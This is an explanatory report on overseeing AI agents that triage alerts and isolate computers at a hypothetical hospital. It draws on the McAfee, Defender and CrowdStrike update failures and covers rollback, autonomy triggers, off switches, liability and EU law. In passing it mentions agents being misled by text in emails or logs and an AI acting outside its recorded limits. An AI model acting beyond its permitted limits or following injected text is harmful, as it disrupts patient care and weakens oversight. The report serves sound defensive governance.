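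Randall Degges of the software company Snyk suggests a way to decide when to stop requiring human approval. A company would log every AI decision, have a person judge whether they would have made the same one, and calculate a score from those judgments. The score is useful if the person judges without seeing the AI's answer. Otherwise, automation bias will raise it. A single score can also hide missed threats, just as an accuracy figure can.

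The hospital can keep human approval but require it for fewer actions. Suppose 20 of the 29 proposed actions would isolate office workstations, which its approval list already allows automatically up to a limit of five. If the hospital raised that limit after testing, nine requests would remain and take 90 minutes a day. Staff could use the 200 minutes saved to read 100 more closed alerts, where the AI's mistakes are hardest to see. They would still have to watch for wrong isolations.

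The most important decisions are about the AI's rules. Letting the AI close a type of alert without anyone reading it affects every such alert until someone changes the rule. That choice deserves hours of an analyst's time and a second person's independent judgement, which is practical because the hospital makes such a choice only a few times a year.

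## Reversing wrong actions and lowering the level

Some wrong actions will get past even a careful reviewer, and the hospital lets its AI take others without review. Reversing a wrong action, called rollback, repairs the damage already done, for example by reconnecting a workstation. But the help desk may have to reconnect the same workstation the next week if a manager doesn't also lower the AI's level, which limits what it can do from then on. Lowering the level alone leaves the workstation offline.

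The best evidence on reversing wrong actions at large scale comes from three faulty updates to security software, in 2010, 2023 and 2024. None involved a decision by a language model, but they show how a mistake spreads through thousands of computers and why repairing it can take far longer than stopping it.

### McAfee, 2010

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released a faulty set of virus definitions, the patterns its software uses to recognise malware. On computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, the software mistook svchost.exe, a legitimate Windows system file, for malware, according to the US government alert *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (US-CERT, 2010). *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) reported that these computers restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections.

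McAfee had not tested the update on that version of Windows with the affected version of its product, according to Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* (2010). The company blamed a recent change to its test environment. In *Follow-up* (2010), a blog post about a talk by a McAfee engineer, Jason adds that an employee had changed the environment to match a government customer's and nobody had changed it back. This account is second-hand but consistent with McAfee's.

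McAfee estimated that the update affected less than 0.5% of its business accounts, as InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* reported. One account may cover a whole company, so that percentage can mislead. InformationWeek also cited a report of 50,000 affected computers at one multinational. The University of Michigan's health system lost about 8,000 of its 25,000 computers, according to Reed (2010), though its spokeswoman said patient care was not compromised. Rhode Island Hospital diverted non-trauma emergency patients and postponed some elective surgery, according to the Associated Press' *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk, reboots PCs* (2010).

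Many organisations had distributed the update through McAfee's central management console. They couldn't use the console to reverse it because the affected computers were no longer on the network, so technicians generally had to repair each one in person. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* cites an estimate of 30 minutes' labour per computer. At that rate, 8,000 computers would take 4,000 hours, or 100 hours each for a team of 40.

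According to Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Apologizes for Win XP Antivirus Meltdown*, McAfee promised more testing of updates that affect critical system files and a list that would protect such files from false detections. Jason also describes plans for easier rollback and a laboratory that would test updates on customers' own standard installations. Customers could already try updates on a few computers first. One of Bruneau's readers did so and said this had worked well for them.

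### Microsoft Defender, 2023

On 13 January 2023, a faulty detection pattern caused Microsoft Defender to begin deleting the shortcuts people use to open programs. The pattern was for a rule about macros, small programs inside Office documents. Woodgate (2023) explained in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* that the fault affected only customers who had set the rule to block. Customers who had set it to audit, which records matches without acting on them, kept their shortcuts. But a similar monitoring setting had left Ireland's health service exposed in 2021.

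The deletions started at 08:51 UTC and Microsoft finished releasing a fix at 18:03, just over nine hours later, according to AppRiver (2023), a reseller that relayed Microsoft's notices. The fix prevented further deletions but did not restore the missing shortcuts. Microsoft supplied a script that could recreate them for "a significant sub-set" of the affected programs, and later versions also searched for copies that Windows had saved. Customers could repair other programs one at a time. Microsoft gave 19 January as the end of the incident and did not publish a total number of affected devices.

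Microsoft promised better testing and deployment, and a change to stop the rule from removing files outside its scope. A customer commenting on Microsoft's blog complained that there were few ways to stage such updates (release them to some computers before the rest). By August 2024, customers could stage the daily detection updates, apply them less often on critical systems, or return Defender's components to an earlier state, according to *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint's Safe Deployment Practices* (Weber, 2024). Weber doesn't say whether the 2023 incident prompted any of these controls.

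### CrowdStrike, 2024

The update that CrowdStrike released on 19 July 2024 crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch in Falcon, its endpoint software. A new type of detection rule had 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so neither the tests nor the first releases exposed the mismatch. The July rules required the software to check that field, so it tried to read a 21st value, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed the computer.

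CrowdStrike describes the rules as "behavioral heuristics", separate from Falcon's AI. It had not released them in stages, which could have let it find the fault on a few machines first.

The faulty file was timestamped 04:09 UTC and its replacement 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to TechTarget. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total. The outage grounded flights and interrupted critical hospital care, according to GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), and led to lawsuits over who should pay.

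CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but that did not help computers that crashed before they could download the replacement. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) advised customers to restart each computer, preferably on a wired connection, to give it a chance to download the corrected file. If it crashed again, they had to start it in Windows' safe mode or recovery environment. Microsoft released a tool that automated the repair, but an administrator still had to start each computer from separate media. By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Falcon's Windows installations online was about 99 per cent of what it had been before.

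CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told a congressional subcommittee that the company would now treat such updates as code and check them more strictly, The Record reported. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes staged releases and a feature that detects repeated crashes and switches the computer to safe mode. According to CrowdStrike's *default_content_update_policy*, customers can now take updates early, delay them for up to 72 hours or pin a category of updates to one version. They can pause most categories, but not the one CrowdStrike calls system-critical.

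A two-hour delay would have protected a customer from CrowdStrike's 2024 file if the company had still withdrawn it after 78 minutes, but a one-hour delay would have been too short. Avoiding Defender's faulty pattern would have required a delay of more than nine hours. Delays also postpone protection against new attacks, and they work only if other customers' computers reveal the fault first. Jason asks what would happen if everyone waited. The hospital could reasonably take updates immediately on a sample of office laptops and wait 12 hours on its scanner consoles.

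### The record for AI agents

There appears to be no well-documented public case from 2025 or 2026 in which a language-model agent in a security product harmed a customer on this scale by taking a wrong response action. This is only mildly reassuring, because vendors still give such agents little power to act alone by default, and a hospital that lost one server for a morning would have little reason to publicise it. The failures caused by the three updates became public because they hit thousands of computers at once.

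An AI vendor can create the same conditions by giving every customer a new model on the same day. Finding all the wrong actions could then be harder than it was in 2023, when Microsoft could give customers a search for every event the faulty rule had produced. An agent may treat identical alerts differently, so the hospital needs a record of each action and the evidence behind it. Text in emails or logs can also mislead an agent, which is a reason to give it narrower permissions.

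### What rollback can restore

Reversing an action restores a setting or an object, but not the time that people lost while it was missing.

| Action | How to reverse it | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | Release it from the security console | Work that needed the network |
| Disable an account | Enable it and rerun any jobs that depend on it | Backups or reports due in the meantime |
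| Quarantine a file | Restore the saved copy to its original folder | The file, if the saved copy has expired |
| Quarantine an email | Release it to the mailbox | A reply that was due that morning |
| Permanently delete a file or email | Recover it from a backup | Anything newer than the backup |
| Stop a program | Start it again | Unsaved work and evidence in memory |
| Send a message outside the hospital | Send a correction | Confidentiality |
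| Close an alert | Reopen it | The time an intruder gained |

Defender's undo function works best when Defender has removed the same harmless file from many computers. It can't recover something that Defender removed without keeping a copy, and Microsoft's recovery instructions in January 2023 relied on scripts and repairs instead. A computer that is switched off or can't start also won't receive the undo command.

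Undoing many actions at once can be dangerous when some of them were right. If the hospital reversed all 29 isolations from one day because 20 were wrong, it would reconnect nine computers with real threats on them. Someone should check each computer first, or at least separate the isolations by cause.

Microsoft also uses "rollback" to mean returning Defender's own components to an earlier state, as in *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment*. This may stop a faulty update from doing more harm, but it won't restore a file the update has removed. Microsoft advises caution when rolling back an update across a large group of devices.

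The hospital should correct the cause before it reverses the actions. If a technician had restored the Windows file in 2010 without correcting the definitions, McAfee's software could have removed it again. Similarly, if the help desk reconnected a workstation while the AI still classified it as compromised, the AI could disconnect it again.

The log should also record the system's state before the AI acted. Suppose the AI disables 40 accounts, but one was already disabled because the nurse it belonged to left last month. The reversal should enable only the other 39, since enabling all 40 would give a former employee access again.

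Every few months, staff could run a short rollback drill in which they isolate a spare computer, disable a test account and quarantine a harmless file and an email, then time how long it takes to restore each one. They should repeat the drill at night and after any large product change, such as Microsoft's removal of separate automated investigations in September 2026. At least one drill should assume that the console can't reach the computer, since technicians had to repair machines by hand in both 2010 and 2024. At 30 minutes each, one technician can repair 16 computers in an eight-hour shift, so the hospital also needs a list of which computers to repair first.

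### Two false isolations in a quarter

Zeltser's sample rule for endpoint isolation makes the AI wait for approval again (L2) after two false isolations in a quarter. If the AI isolated an office workstation for each of the hospital's 29 flagged alerts a day, 20 of those isolations would be wrong. The chance that at least two of the first three were wrong is 78 per cent, so the AI would probably lose its permission to act without approval within hours, and certainly on the first day. Yet with the invented costs used earlier, isolating workstations automatically was $41,000 a day cheaper than waiting for approval.

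Zeltser might reply that this AI should never have had the permission, because his sample row first requires accurate isolations for a quarter. That is consistent, but the hospital would still bear the cost of the delays. The trigger is based only on the number of mistakes, regardless of what each one costs or how much damage the correct isolations prevent. Two wrong isolations of office workstations, at $200 each, are enough to lower the level, while one wrong isolation of the laboratory server, at $100,000, is not.

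The cost calculation leaves out the help desk's capacity, the effect of repeated disruption on one person, and signs that something has broken. With nine real threats a day, automatic isolation would be cheaper until the AI was wrongly isolating more than 225 workstations a day. Reconnecting that many, at 15 minutes each, would take the help desk 56 hours. The calculation also counts a doctor losing access to the same laptop three times in a week as three separate losses of $200, when by the third the doctor may be looking for a way to remove the software. And if wrong isolations jumped from 20 a day to 100, something would clearly have broken, but automatic isolation would still look cheaper.

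A better trigger starts from the error rate that the hospital has knowingly accepted. If the AI makes 20 wrong isolations on an average day and the mistakes are independent, chance alone would produce 35 or more less than once a year. A day with 35 is therefore a good reason to stop and look for a cause. The hospital could use these triggers, adjusting the numbers after its trial:

| Event | Response |
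|---|---|
| 35 wrong workstation isolations in a day | Require approval for workstations until someone finds the cause |
| Five wrong isolations from one cause within an hour | Require approval for that detection |
| One wrong automatic isolation of the radiology workstation | Review the permission the next morning |
| The help desk takes more than 15 minutes to reverse an isolation | Find more staff or lower the limit on automatic isolations |
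| An intrusion follows an alert that the AI closed | Have a person read every alert of that type |
| The AI acts outside its recorded limits | Switch off its response actions |

Each wrong isolation needs a label the same day, or the count will be too late to be useful. The help desk should therefore record why it released a computer. "User complained" is not enough, because users may also complain when the isolated computer is infected.

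Under Zeltser's rules, only the accountable person may raise the AI's level. But any analyst on duty should be able to lower it without calling a meeting, and the accountable person can decide later whether to restore it. Zeltser suggests measuring the time between a trigger and the change in the product's settings, and says a lag of days may be tolerable for some permissions. For automatic isolation at the hospital, even a one-day lag means another 20 wrong actions, so the settings should change within the shift.

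If the hospital lowers the level so that isolations need approval, none will happen at night unless someone is available to approve them. The hospital should therefore arrange night-time cover or a milder automatic action before it needs to lower the level.

### Expiry dates and model changes

Triggers work only if somebody notices the event. Zeltser therefore gives every row of the matrix an expiry date, after which any permission above L2 drops to approval until the accountable person renews it. That person should base the renewal on the AI's recent record. By default, the interval matches a cycle the organisation already has, such as its annual policy review, though his sample row for cleaning up firewall rules expires after six months.

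Under the expiry rule, permission ends on a set date regardless of how well the AI performs. An unreliable AI keeps its permission until that date, and a reliable one can lose it because a manager is on holiday and doesn't renew it. Renewal can also become a formality, so Zeltser counts renewals without recorded evidence as a sign that the system has failed.

When a row expires, a person must approve even the AI's searches, a burden Zeltser intends as pressure to renew promptly. At the hospital, this would halt triage. If the AI ran five searches for each of 1,000 daily alerts, staff would have 5,000 requests to approve each day. The hospital could put alert triage and isolation in separate rows with different expiry dates, so that a late renewal for one doesn't stop the other. Expiry dates should fall on weekday mornings, with a month's warning and a named deputy.

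Zeltser says a significant change to the AI's model or version should also reopen the decision. The three incidents, caused by a set of virus definitions, a detection pattern and a file of rules, suggest interpreting "significant" broadly. CrowdStrike had not treated its file as code because it contained only configuration information. For an AI agent, new instructions, a new connection to another system or a lesson learned from analysts' feedback could matter as much as a new model.

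The hospital can't review every change, because Microsoft may update Defender's detection patterns several times a day. It can handle those updates with staged release and the daily error count. Microsoft lets customers choose when groups of devices receive the daily updates during their gradual release. Changes to the model or its instructions are rarer, so the hospital can require approval for every action until the new version has passed a test on the labelled alerts from the trial. Vendors could make this easier by announcing such changes in advance and letting customers keep the old version while they test, as CrowdStrike now does for its detection content.

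### The emergency off switch

An off switch is for when the AI is doing harm and nobody yet knows why. It should stop response actions but leave the rest of the product running, because the hospital still needs its alerts, logs and antivirus. A product may need more than one switch. In Defender, for example, lowering the automation level won't stop attack disruption.

The procedure should fit on one page:

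1. Stop new response actions, either for the faulty detection or for the whole product if the cause is unclear.
2. Cancel any actions still waiting to run, including on computers that are switched off.
3. Tell the wards and the help desk which machines are offline, and ask the vendor whether other customers have the same problem.
4. Save the logs, then reverse the wrong actions, starting with the machines that patients depend on.
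5. Leave the switch off until the accountable person has seen the cause and a successful test.

Someone on every shift needs the authority and the password to use the switch. If only the vendor can operate it, other customers may be calling at the same time, and the vendor may not have a quick fix. According to Jason, McAfee learned in 2010 that it had no fast way to warn its customers about a bad update, and that it could not withdraw the update quickly because copies had already spread to many servers.

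Even with a good switch, a technician can't react as fast as the software acts. If the AI isolated one laptop a second and a technician took five minutes to react, 300 laptops would be offline. An automatic cap works sooner, but Zeltser's limit of five workstations applies to each incident, and a product might treat 300 false alarms as 300 incidents. The hospital should add an hourly limit on automatic isolations across all incidents. A limit of ten would leave room for a normal day's work, when the AI flags 29 alerts in 24 hours, and the eleventh isolation would page the on-call lead.

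## Assigning accountability between vendor and customer

Turning off an AI feature stops it from doing further damage, but someone still has to pay for and explain what has already happened. Suppose the hypothetical hospital's AI wrongly isolates the laboratory server for a morning, costing $100,000, or closes an alert about a real threat as a false alarm, and a week later the intruder encrypts the hospital's files. In both cases, who pays depends largely on the contract, while who has to explain the decision depends on the law and the hospital's own arrangements.

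### What vendors promise and disclaim

CrowdStrike's standard terms limited its liability to "fees paid" when its faulty update crashed customers' computers in 2024, according to *CrowdStrike's Terms* (2024), a blog's copy of a Business Insider report. Elizabeth Burgin Waller, a lawyer quoted there, said customers on those terms could expect no more than a refund. Caps of this kind are common in software contracts. The account of CrowdStrike's terms is second-hand, and the company may have changed them since, so buyers should read the current version.

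If the hospital has paid $150,000 for its security product, a cap at that amount would cover the whole loss from the server but only 3 per cent of the loss from a $5 million ransomware attack. The hospital might recover even less, because software contracts often exclude "consequential" losses (those that follow indirectly from a fault), and a vendor could argue that cancelled clinics count as consequential.

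The hospital would also have to show that the vendor broke a promise. CrowdStrike usually warrants that its cloud services will perform in line with applicable industry standards and, in all important respects, with their documentation, according to its financial report for the quarter to 30 April 2026. One missed threat would not necessarily breach that warranty, since no security product catches everything. A customer that wants a firmer promise needs a number in the contract, such as a maximum missed-threat rate on an agreed set of test attacks.

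CrowdStrike also offers customers of Falcon Complete, its managed service, a limited warranty that covers certain costs of a security breach. The warranty might help the hospital with the missed threat, but probably not with the laboratory server, because isolating a server by mistake isn't a breach. CrowdStrike reports no material costs so far from its warranties and indemnities. That could mean few of these customers suffer breaches, or that the warranty's conditions are hard to meet.

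BT, the British telecoms company, sells a managed service built on CrowdStrike's software, and its terms set out who is responsible for wrong actions. The customer signs a policy document that lists the devices on which BT may act automatically. BT accepts no responsibility for the effects of an automatic action on a device unless the customer had told BT to exclude that device. If the hospital forgot to exclude the laboratory server, the hospital would bear the loss. After BT quarantines a device, the customer must clean it up and confirm this before BT reconnects it.

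BT's arrangement is reasonable in one respect, because the hospital, unlike BT, knows which of its machines matter. But a correct list of exclusions doesn't stop an AI from mistaking harmless activity on 300 ordinary laptops for an attack, and BT and CrowdStrike are better placed than the hospital to prevent that.

Some buyers negotiate better protection. One public-sector contract on Contracts Finder, the UK government's contract register, uses CrowdStrike's terms but requires professional indemnity insurance of at least £1 million for each claim. Insurance makes it more likely that a supplier can pay, but it doesn't by itself raise the cap on the supplier's liability, so a buyer should check both clauses together.

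### Delta's lawsuit, two years later

Delta Air Lines is testing limits like these in court. Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reports that Delta's chief executive put the airline's losses from the 2024 outage at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer put CrowdStrike's liability at less than $10 million. If the lawyer is right, Delta can recover less than 2 per cent of its claimed losses.

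CrowdStrike relies on the contract it signed with Delta in June 2022. The contract limits liability and excludes indirect, incidental, punitive and consequential damages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike also invokes Georgia's economic loss rule, NBC Philadelphia reported. The rule generally stops a company from avoiding its contract by presenting a financial loss as a separate legal wrong, such as negligence.

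Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* describes most of Delta's claims as surviving, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* describes what remains as a much narrower case in which the contract will probably cap damages.

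The most important surviving claim is gross negligence, because courts often refuse to let a contract limit liability for it. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the update on a single computer. Ellerbe ruled that these allegations were enough for the claim to continue, but at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true. The parties were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike reported on the quarter to April 2026, so the case doesn't yet show whether careless testing can override a cap on liability.

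People without a contract with the vendor have done worse. Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike over their cancelled flights, and a federal court in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025. According to CrowdStrike (2025), the court held that the Airline Deregulation Act, which bars state-law claims about airline services, applied even though the passengers had sued a software company rather than an airline. An appeal court agreed on 20 May 2026. On 22 September, Curley (2026) reported that a passenger had asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case.

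Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* describes the passengers' defeat as shielding CrowdStrike from its customers' own customers. That is true of airlines, but a vendor couldn't use the same defence against a hospital's patients, because they don't fall under the Airline Deregulation Act.

Shareholders also sued, claiming that CrowdStrike had misled them about its testing. The same Texas judge dismissed that case in January 2026, and the shareholders didn't appeal, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*.

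CrowdStrike reported about $196 million in expenses, after insurance, for the outage and related matters between the outage and April 2026. But it describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and fully covered by insurance. A vendor can therefore have strong financial reasons to avoid a disaster even when its customers recover little.

After an incident, a customer can also lose rights by accepting help. CrowdStrike offered affected customers a "commitment package". Its terms call CrowdStrike and its insurers "Releasees" and the customer and its insurers "Releasors", the usual words for those freed from claims and those giving them up. The hospital should show such an offer to its lawyer and its insurer before signing, because an insurer that pays for a loss often wants to recover the money from whoever caused it.

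The hospital's own insurance may not fill the gap either. United Airlines' cyber insurer denies that it owes anything for the same outage, arguing that third parties have already compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The hospital should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers a shutdown caused by its own security software rather than by an attacker.

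### Whether switching a feature on moves responsibility

With caps like these, switching on automatic isolation shifts less financial risk than a customer might expect. The hospital already bore most of the loss from a ransomware attack while the feature was off. Switching it on raises the hospital's risk from wrong isolations but lowers its risk from slow responses.

A default-off setting changes who decides whether the feature runs. If the feature arrived switched on, the hospital can fairly ask the vendor why, but if an administrator read a warning and switched it on, the vendor can point to that choice. The setting therefore gives the customer control and the vendor a useful defence. That defence is fair for choices the customer could understand, such as which machines to include, but much weaker for a fault in the model, which the customer could neither see nor correct.

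A practical division is for each side to answer for what it can change:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The hospital let the AI isolate a server that it should have excluded | Hospital |
| The AI exceeded the limit set in the console | Vendor |
| A new model began closing alerts that the old one flagged | Vendor for the change; hospital if it had notice and skipped its test |
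| A provider's analyst ignored a flagged alert | Provider |
| Nobody was on call to approve an isolation | Hospital, unless it had bought that cover |

Few standard contracts will follow this table exactly, but the hospital can use it in negotiations to ask for a higher liability cap for failures in the vendor's rows. Early notice of model changes, access to the logs after an incident and help reversing wrong actions may be worth more to the hospital than a refund, so it should ask for those too.

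### The European duties

European Union law also assigns duties to vendors and customers. Four laws are relevant to an AI triage tool, and the AI Act probably matters least.

The AI Act's human-oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, the maker of such a system must design it so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support.

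An ordinary triage tool is very unlikely to count as high-risk AI under the category for safety components in critical digital infrastructure, because Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. That exclusion may not cover a tool that also has other purposes, and a recital guides how a law is interpreted but is not itself a rule. If the hospital also used the AI to score its employees' behaviour for their managers, the system could fall into the separate high-risk category for employment.

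The high-risk duties also haven't started. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). A hospital can still apply Article 26's test to its own approvers, because the technician woken at two in the morning needs training, authority and support.

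The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, because alerts contain names, email addresses and sometimes patients' data. Article 25 requires the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to process only the data necessary for each purpose by default. For triage, the controller is normally the hospital, which is responsible for a default that processes too much data even if the vendor chose it. If the vendor uses the data to train models for its own purposes, it will probably be a controller for that use and have the same duty.

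Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Suspending a nurse's account for a week because the AI labelled her an insider threat might have such an effect, though isolating a laptop for 15 minutes clearly wouldn't. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. Article 22 may therefore still apply to the nurse's suspension if an analyst simply approves whatever the AI recommends. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so lawyers should check its current wording.

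NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, applies to organisations rather than to particular tools. It covers most medium and large healthcare providers, as well as managed security providers. Under Article 20, an organisation's management must approve its cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training, and can be held liable for failures. The hospital's board should know that software may disconnect computers without human approval, though it doesn't have to approve every setting. It can't satisfy the directive by leaving the matter to a vendor. National laws fill in the details, and several countries missed the 17 October 2024 deadline for passing them.

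From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of hardware and software to supply products in a secure default configuration, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. The Act classes antivirus and SIEM software as "important" products, which face stricter checks. A triage service that runs only in the cloud and isn't part of a product the Act covers may fall outside its scope.

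The meaning of "secure by default" is as debatable here as in CISA's guidance, so a vendor cannot use the phrase to decide whether to turn on automatic isolation by default. Until regulators or standards bodies settle the matter, the vendor should record the risks it weighed for each default setting.

| Law | Who has the duty | Does it apply to an ordinary triage tool? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: human oversight | Makers and users of high-risk AI | Very probably not | 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
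| GDPR: data protection by default | Controller, normally the hospital | Yes, where it handles personal data | In force since 2018 |
| GDPR: automated decisions | Controller | Rarely, unless it seriously affects a person | In force since 2018 |
| NIS2: management duties | Management of covered organisations | Yes, as part of the organisation's security | National laws due by 17 October 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: secure default | Maker | Yes for installed software; perhaps not for a separate cloud service | 11 December 2027 |

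### Taking the blame without having control

These laws assign duties to organisations, but after an incident people often look for an individual to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person with little control over an automated system can be blamed for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. She named the problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

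One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although their control panel had misled them about a valve that was stuck open. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. The people in both cases made mistakes, but Elish argues that the focus on those mistakes drew attention away from the designs and decisions that had made them likely.

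An analyst who approves isolations under time pressure can be in the same position. Suppose an outbreak produces 29 requests at once and the hospital expects them all answered within 29 minutes. The analyst has one minute for each decision, though a careful one takes ten. She sees only the AI's summary of each request. The seventeenth is to isolate the laboratory server. She approves it, the wards lose access to their test results, and the log shows her name beside the decision.

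The analyst had the power to refuse, but how well she could use it depended on the vendor, which designed the screen, and her managers, who decided how many requests one person would handle. Her mistake was also predictable. More than half of the analysts in Bono's phishing trial accepted a false "malicious" verdict, and they didn't have 28 other requests waiting. If half of all analysts would make the same error, disciplining her won't stop others from making it.

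The analogy fails when the reviewer has real control. If the only request that night is for the laboratory server, and the analyst has ten minutes and the raw records but approves it without opening them, it is fair to hold him responsible. After a wrong approval, the hospital can separate such cases by asking:

1. Did the screen show the fact that would have changed the decision, or could the analyst have found it in the time allowed?
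2. Could the analyst refuse or ask for help without being penalised for slowness?
3. Would another trained analyst, given the same screen and the same queue, have refused?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the hospital should look at the conditions before it looks at the analyst. It can test the third question by giving the case to colleagues who don't know the outcome. Elish's cases show how blame can shift, but they don't measure how often it shifts to security analysts, and no one else appears to have measured this either.

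### Why a named person is still needed

Someone should still be named as accountable, because if blame is spread across the vendor, the board, the managers and the analyst, each can wait for another to fix the problem. Splunk's field CTO argues in TechRadar that when systems act independently, responsibility stays with named leaders, usually the CISO, because an AI can't answer to a board or reassure a regulator. Keven Knight, whom Leehealey quotes, places responsibility lower in the organization, with the analyst, whose accountability he says can't be transferred.

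The analyst and the named leader can both be accountable if each answers for a different decision. The analyst answers for how she handled a request, given the time and evidence she had. The leader answers for letting the AI act, the number of requests, and whether anyone is on call. The leader's decision matters more because it affects every alert.

A leader can also become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they couldn't prevent. This could happen to a CISO who is named the owner of night-time isolations after asking for night cover that the finance director refused to fund. The owner should have the power to lower the AI's level of autonomy, change the staffing or stop using the product. If the CISO can only lower the level of autonomy, the record should list who controls the staffing and who can stop using the product.

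### Identities and logs

The hospital can't assign accountability if it can't tell who did what. Microsoft lets customers run its phishing triage agent under an existing user account, but recommends a new identity made for AI agents. If an administrator connected the agent to an analyst's everyday account, the log could record the agent's actions as hers, such as closing hundreds of emails overnight. The agent would also inherit all her permissions, including any it didn't need.

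A separate identity prevents both problems. Microsoft recommends giving the agent only the permissions its task requires, and giving the people who monitor it at least the same access. Otherwise the agent could close an email based on evidence its supervisors can't open. If the hospital uses one agent for both triage and isolation, it should give the agent a different identity for each job, so that the triage identity can't disconnect a computer.

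Microsoft's agent assigns each alert to itself and tags the incident, and analysts can view the steps that led to its verdict. When an analyst changes a verdict, the product keeps the reason for audit, even if the analyst chooses not to teach it to the agent. This is a good basis for reviewing a closed email. For a response action, the hospital also needs to know who had permitted it. An entry for the alert at two in the morning might look like this:

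| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Acted | Isolation agent, model version 4.2 |
| Evidence | Program read stored passwords at 02:00:14; three searches returned records, one returned nothing |
| Action | Isolated radiology workstation at 02:00:41 |
| Approver | None; automatic because no technician was on duty |
| Permission | Record 7, owned by the SOC manager |
| Reversal | Help desk released the workstation at 02:19 after confirming a booked test |

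The "permission" line links an action to the person who authorised that kind of action. Without it, an investigator would find that nobody approved the isolation and might wrongly conclude that nobody was responsible.

The agent should not be able to edit or delete its own log. If the hospital kept entries for only 90 days, they would often be gone before anyone asked why the AI had closed the first alert, because espionage in Mandiant's data typically went undiscovered for about four months. A year is a safer minimum. Because the log contains personal data, the hospital should write down why it needs to keep entries that long and restrict who may read them.

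### A signature or a switch

According to *Governing Autonomous Response*, the managed-security company Vijilan never switches on autonomous response by default and requires explicit written authorisation from a client's executive to activate it. Vijilan treats this authorisation as accepting a business risk, because the client takes on a new kind of failure. By contrast, one person with Microsoft's Security Administrator role can set up, pause or remove Microsoft's phishing agent, which closes emails that it classifies as harmless. Microsoft's listed requirements don't include an executive's approval.

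A switch is faster than a signed record and suits a feature that does little harm. An administrator who wants the AI to summarise scripts shouldn't have to wait for the chief executive's approval. But an administrator who can turn on automatic isolation usually lacks the authority to accept the risk of closing a hospital ward. An organisation can require a signed record before anyone uses the switch, though it then has to check the console for unsigned changes.

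A client's signature protects Vijilan in a dispute as well as showing that the client was informed, but an executive may sign a page of technical terms without understanding them. The form should therefore state the expected harm in figures. At the hospital, wrongly isolating office workstations could cost about $4,000 a day, or almost $1.5 million a year. Waiting for approval would cost far more, but an executive who has seen only the cost of waiting hasn't meaningfully accepted the risk of wrong isolations.

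Only switching the feature on should require a signature, not switching it off.

Many organisations don't even have a general rule to build on. In 2026, 39 per cent told SANS that they used generative AI informally with no policy. An administrator at one of these organisations who switches on a triage agent breaks no rule, and nobody has agreed to answer for the result. The share of organisations that control their use of generative AI is probably no higher than the 41 per cent with a strict policy, because having a policy doesn't guarantee that anyone follows it.

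### A decision record for isolating workstations

A small organisation can start with one page for each action that could do serious harm. The hospital's page for isolating workstations uses the invented costs and limits from its earlier decisions. A real page would name the person in each role.

| Item | Record 7: isolation of workstations |
|---|---|
| Permission | The AI may isolate up to five office workstations per incident without approval, and no more than ten across all incidents in an hour |
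| Radiology workstation | A technician approves; automatic if none is available |
| Not covered | Servers and scanner consoles; deleting files; closing alerts |
| Reason | Per flagged office alert, acting automatically costs about $138 and waiting about $1,552 |
| Evidence | In the trial, 31 per cent of proposed isolations were correct; the break-even point for office workstations is 3.8 per cent |
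| Accepted harm | Up to 20 wrong isolations a day, costing about $4,000 |
| Owner | SOC manager, who may lower the level, change the rota and call in on-call staff |
| Authorised by | Chief executive, in writing, after the board's briefing on automatic response |
| Analyst's duty | Open the evidence before approving, and refuse or ask for help if it is unclear; not answerable for an overloaded queue |
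| Who can switch it off | Any analyst on duty, at once and without permission |
| Reversal | Help desk, within 15 minutes, by day and by night |
| Agent's identity | Used only for isolation; can isolate and release workstations and nothing else |
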